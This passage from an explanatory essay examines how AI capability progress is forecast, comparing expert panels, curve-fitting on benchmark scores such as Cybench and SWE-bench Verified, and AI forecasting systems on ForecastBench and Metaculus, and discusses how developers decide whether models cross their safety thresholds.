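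A reader commented on FRI's post that the section had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. By this count, GPT-5.2 added only two problems to the total, though it was the first model to solve five by itself.

Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers. GPT-5.2's score of five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. A model with a true rate of 14% would get five or more right about 5% of the time. If ten such models were tested and their results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one got five or more right. The result is therefore fairly weak evidence of how good GPT-5.2 is at hard programming problems.

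It is much stronger evidence about the forecast. The experts had to predict the highest score, and FRI says the 2026 question will resolve to at least 33%, however later models do on newer problems. A forecaster who knew there were 15 problems and many models should have assigned a substantial probability to a model getting a high score by luck.

These two results can't show how accurate the panel is overall. Some of its questions closed at the end of 2025, but FRI does not appear to have published an accuracy score. Both questions were about records, which can only rise, so checking them early makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress, as it did with the biology forecasts. A fair assessment would need to cover every closed question, including those about electricity use, hiring and investment.

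### Questions the panel settles by voting

FRI has asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, because no test score can settle the question. FRI's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

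The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median date was 2050. A person who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, not 50%. The median chance of arrival by 2065, on the same assumption, was 75%, so that person's overall probability would pass 50% around 2057.

The AI 2025 survey left the decision to one organiser, which a vote avoids. But a vote measures opinion, so forecasters have to predict what future panelists will be willing to call AGI as well as what AI will be able to do. The panel's membership may change, and people who had forecast a late date would have a reason to vote no. FRI has committed to only three years of surveys, so it is unclear who would vote in 2060.

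An earlier question of this kind caused a dispute. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these as the experts' probabilities for the two scenarios.

Critics objected online that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The invented forecasters below all expect an average of 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", but they disagree about how likely "rapid" is to get the most votes.

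| Forecaster | What she or he expects | Average share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Exactly 23% will choose it | 23% | 0% |
| Kira | 23% chance that everyone chooses it, otherwise nobody | 23% | 23% |
| Leo | 46% chance that half choose it and the rest split evenly, otherwise nobody | 23% | 46% |

Kira also has to know how FRI will score her, because different scoring rules would reward different answers. Her average is 23%, but her median is zero, since she thinks most likely nobody will choose "rapid".

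FRI accepted the criticism. In December 2025 it changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, since anyone who expected AI to stall still had to choose it. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and some homes have robots that can make coffee. One of the researchers replied that the slow scenario would also be the "best match" for any slower outcome, and that some panelists thought it had already arrived. The software part looks less ambitious now that Claude Opus 4.6 has reached a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, though on tidier tasks than most freelance jobs.

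The wording still matters because the Forecasting Research Institute has used progress scenarios as assumptions in later surveys. For example, its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. At most one of these forecasts can be scored. If the panel's vote decides which scenario came true, a nearly even split in 2030 would make it hard to tell which forecast to score.

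### The closest question to a safety threshold

The panel does not appear to have published a question about when a developer will declare that a model has crossed the developer's own capability threshold. The closest question, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked in May and June 2026, was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

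On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. FRI ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling follows the question's wording, but forecasters who correctly expected governments to start restricting dangerous models in 2026 get no credit.

Panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold an earlier Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for one. Others thought such voluntary restraint made government action less necessary. If the second group is right, models could cross several companies' thresholds while the answer to FRI's question remains no.

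## Trend extrapolation and AI forecasters as alternatives to human panels

Panels take weeks to recruit and question, and several of those described so far underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise. A laboratory could instead use a formula to extend the trend in past scores, or ask an AI system built for forecasting. Extending the current trend beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

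### How to extend a trend

The forecaster chooses a measure and collects every score that set a record, with its date. Then she chooses a curve. A measure with no upper limit, such as METR's time horizon, suits an exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals. A percentage can't pass 100, so for most tests an S-curve makes more sense. It rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens near the top. If *p* is the score as a fraction and *t* is time, the usual S-curve is

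*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*)), which is the same as ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

The right-hand version is a straight line, so ordinary regression gives *a* and *b*. At a score of 90% the left side equals ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.197, and the crossing date is therefore

*t* = (2.197 − *a*) ÷ *b*

### An example with hacking scores

Cybench, the hacking test in the AI 2025 survey, takes its tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. TakeoverBench's *Cyber-offense* lists scores from the test's official leaderboard, where seven models had set records by September 2025.

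| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15 February 2024 | 8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 18% |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55% |

Suppose a forecaster in October 2025 wants to know when a model will reach 90%. With time measured in months from the first record, in February 2024, regression gives *a* = −2.295 and *b* = 0.121. The fitted trend crosses 90% after (2.197 + 2.295) ÷ 0.121 ≈ 37 months, in March 2027. Other reasonable choices give very different dates.

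| Curve | Fitted to all seven records | Fitted to the three from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | March 2026 | February 2026 |
| S-curve | March 2027 | September 2026 |
| Straight line | May 2027 | June 2026 |

The exponential and the S-curve both pass within six points of all seven records, yet their dates are a year apart. The exponential can't be right for long, because it passes 100% about five weeks after it reaches 90%. Leaving out the 2024 records makes the S-curve's date six months earlier, since scores rose faster in 2025. Anthropic later reported 79% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) dates to November. Adding that one score to the seven records moves the S-curve's date to October 2026, nearly as large a shift.

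The forecaster also needs an interval. A simple method is to leave out each record in turn and refit the curve, which gives dates from February to June 2027. This narrow range shows only how much the date depends on any one record. It doesn't account for the chance that the S-curve is the wrong curve or that progress will speed up.

Her choice of measure also matters, because the leaderboard gives a model one attempt at each task. With ten attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven months earlier, solved 35.9%, according to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025). An S-curve through those two scores reaches 90% in February 2026. The ten-attempt score may be the better measure of danger, since an attacker can usually try again.

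In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93% with one attempt per task, about a year earlier than the seven-record S-curve had predicted. The exponential gave the closest prediction, although the forecaster would have had good reason to reject it.

The outcome is also somewhat uncertain. Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks, so Opus 4.6 would have needed to solve about half of the missing three to reach 90% on the full test. Two months later, Anthropic said that its grading had marked some successful solutions as wrong, and it revised the scores of earlier models. Opus 4.5's score rose to 89%, on a slightly smaller set of tasks. The revised score puts a model within a point of the threshold in November 2025, when a forecaster using the scores then available would have expected reaching it to take most of another year.

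### A published forecast and how it fared

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made forecasts with specific dates for three tests of AI agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Few models had scores on these tests, so the researchers worked in two steps. They first fitted a straight line to show how the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena rose with release date. Visitors to that site pick the better of two models' answers, and the site uses their choices to calculate ratings like those of chess players. The researchers then fitted an S-curve to show how test scores rise with the rating, using every model and not only the record-holders.

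They compared six methods by backtesting, fitting each method to older data and checking its forecasts against newer data. Across 38 models and six question-answering tests, predicting scores directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points, while predicting the Arena rating first and then the score gave 9.5. Another two-step method did slightly better, at 8.2, but it needed each model's results on many other tests. Some of the backtests looked only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of a year or more would be.

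The AI 2025 survey, which closed a month before the paper came out, asked about the same three tests. The table compares the survey's medians for the end of 2025 with the researchers' forecasts for January 2026, which use the best reported scores where available.

| Test | Trend forecast | Survey median | Best result by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
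| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two tests, the formula and the crowd made nearly the same errors, with forecasts that were too high for software and too low for hacking. On RE-Bench, the crowd was almost exactly right and the formula was far too low. The researchers had warned that the formula's forecast might be too conservative because METR, which supplied the scores, had put little effort into getting the models to perform at their best. Respondents could allow for this, but the formula was fitted to the scores as they stood. Three tests are too few to show that people generally forecast better than formulas.

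Pimpale and colleagues also gave dates for reaching a high score, with 95% intervals from refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data.

| Level | Forecast date | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By end of 2025 |

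The SWE-bench forecast was very accurate. Rathod (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, citing documentation that Anthropic published on 7 April. AI systems crossed the Cybench threshold ten months before the forecast date and two months before the forecast interval began. Even if all three intervals were well calibrated and independent, there would be about a 14% chance of at least one miss, so this miss is only mild evidence that they were too narrow. The RE-Bench interval contained the result, but at nearly eight years it was too wide to plan around.

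### What a trend cannot supply

Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models that had improved through larger initial training. They warned that reasoning models, which use more computing power on each answer, could bring faster progress than they forecast. Developers can also decide to train for a particular skill. According to Anthropic, Claude's hacking ability had been a by-product of general improvement until 2025, but for Sonnet 4.5 a small team worked specifically on finding and patching security flaws. Nobody could have predicted that decision from earlier scores. The team avoided training that clearly favoured attackers, such as writing malware. Even so, Sonnet 4.5 did better on Cybench with one attempt per task than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, did with ten.

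In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar break in its measure of overall capability, with progress speeding up at Mythos Preview. The size of the speed-up varied a lot with the data and method Anthropic used. Anthropic attributed it to particular advances by human researchers. Forecasters could see the speed-up in the data only once the model existed.

Extrapolating a trend also can't predict whether a developer will declare that a model has reached a threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests that Anthropic had been using to rule out that a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. For example, it sped up a small training program 34-fold, when the cutoff was fourfold, and scored 0.61 on a set of research tasks, just above the cutoff of 0.60. Anyone extrapolating those scores would have predicted a crossing, but Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the threshold.

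Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with the last five and found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It doesn't report following up with the other eleven, some of whom might also have changed their minds. Anyone forecasting this decision would have had to predict whom Anthropic would ask and how it would follow up.

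Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Rathod describes the restriction as a judgement call that Anthropic's policy did not require. Even a perfect forecast of Cybench scores would not have predicted when Anthropic would make that decision.

Finally, a new test has no past scores to extrapolate from. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the test no longer provided much information about the best models. Epoch AI found that near-maximum scores on some tests had helped to hide how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Harder tests avoid this problem but start without a trend. For example, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one outside tester's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert more than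 ten hours. Because every earlier model had failed, the pass-or-fail results gave forecasters no trend to extend. Partial credit would help, because forecasters could follow the number of steps that each model completed before any model finished.

### The parity claim on ForecastBench

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that makes it search for evidence, produce several forecasts and combine them. In principle, it can consider factors that trend extrapolation leaves out, such as a company's incentives or an announcement about a new training method.

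FRI compares such systems with people on ForecastBench. FRI generates half of the questions, called dataset questions, automatically from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Companies can enter systems that use any tools, and each system appears on the main leaderboard 50 days after it is entered.

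In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

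"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". FRI gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is low enough to establish a difference, but a test with too few questions can miss a real one.

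FRI last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so they and the newest AI systems answered different questions, and their scores can't be compared directly. Suppose superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.10 on the old questions and an AI system averages 0.08 on the new ones, where lower is better. If the new questions are easier and superforecasters would have scored 0.07 on them, the system is still less accurate. FRI has to estimate statistically how superforecasters would have scored on the new questions, and it acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable with time.

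Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected at once. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites randomised research in which teams outperformed individuals. FRI's use of a median partly answers this objection, since combining separate forecasts removes many individual errors, but it doesn't replace discussion or updating on later news.

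Good Judgment also criticised the questions. For example, it considers the market question of whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup to be effectively a dataset question. It also asked whether AI systems forecast independently. In an earlier FRI analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so it was nearly copying them. It is not known whether the current leaders do the same.

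Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their advantage was tiny. Their Brier score was 0, and a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.0064.

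FRI said it would collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment replied that forecasts from another one-off round would also go out of date, and proposed a continuous public competition in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions. The two organisations disagree less than their headlines suggest, because FRI itself lists the age of its human forecasts as a caveat and calls the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

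### Metaculus's comparisons

Metaculus had its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions before anyone knew the outcomes, which avoids the problem with the old human forecasts. It then compared a team of professionals with a team of the best bots. To score each yes-or-no question, Metaculus divided the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, took the natural logarithm, and multiplied by 100. A negative score means the professionals did better.

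| Quarter | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, for example 57% when the professionals gave 70%. Good Judgment cites these results as evidence that people are still ahead. But the last of the four quarters ended a year before FRI's announcement, and the systems have improved a lot since then.

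Metaculus also runs a continuing leaderboard, on which its professional forecasters still led every individual bot in May 2026. The best bot was about 16 points behind. The leaderboard tests models with simple prompts, and Metaculus estimates that building a good forecasting program around a model improves its forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the model itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* adjusted for this in July 2026 and estimated that the best systems scored about 31 points and the professionals 36, which would put parity around six months away.

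Tournament results from 2026 are harder to interpret because each tournament has only about 50 questions. In the spring Metaculus Cup, people took the top two places and Preseen's AI system came third. Partway through the summer Cup, the same system was in 40th place. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten by then, so luck clearly plays a large part for both people and AI systems.

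These comparisons conflict less than they first appear to, because they used different human forecasters and different kinds of questions. Metaculus compared AI systems with teams of professionals who had current information, and its questions were written by hand. FRI used forecasts that superforecasters had made two years earlier, mostly working alone, and generated many of its questions from data series that suit a machine. AI systems may well have caught up with a lone superforecaster on routine questions while remaining behind a good team on unusual ones.

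### Whether AI forecasters can date a threshold

Neither FRI's announcement nor Good Judgment's reply gives separate results for questions about AI capabilities, and Metaculus's headline scores pool all subjects. So there is no established record of how well AI forecasters predict capability thresholds. Their overall accuracy is poor evidence of this, because superforecasters have an excellent record in geopolitics but still underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

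AI forecasters' performance would probably vary with the kind of question. Benchmark questions resemble dataset questions because they have past scores, so an AI system could fit several curves to those scores and adjust for news about how each developer ran the test. On declaration questions, a system that relies on market prices would have little to copy, since very few people answered the Metaculus copies of the questions about OpenAI's ratings. On effect questions, a system would have hardly any past trials to learn from.

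Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The blogger, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was too unlike the ones these systems had been tested on. He may be right, but neither he nor anyone who accepts the estimates has a record of similar forecasts to check.

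Building that record from old questions is difficult, so the forecasts have to be made before the results are known. The training data of a model trained in late 2026 may include Opus 4.6's 93% score on Cybench, in which case asking the model to forecast that score as if it were still 2025 would test recall. Even with an older model, a web search can turn up pages written after the event.

AI forecasts would be cheap to collect. One FutureSearch forecast cost $8 and took five minutes, during which the system consulted 212 sources. Each month, a laboratory could put every threshold question to several such systems, alongside a fitted curve and its human panel, and store the answers without showing them to the people who decide on declarations. It could also vary the wording, such as by asking separately about "cannot rule out" and a formal declaration, which would be tedious for a human panel.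 The benchmark questions in the 2026 AI forecasting survey close at the end of December and offer an early chance to score people, curves and AI systems on the same outcomes.
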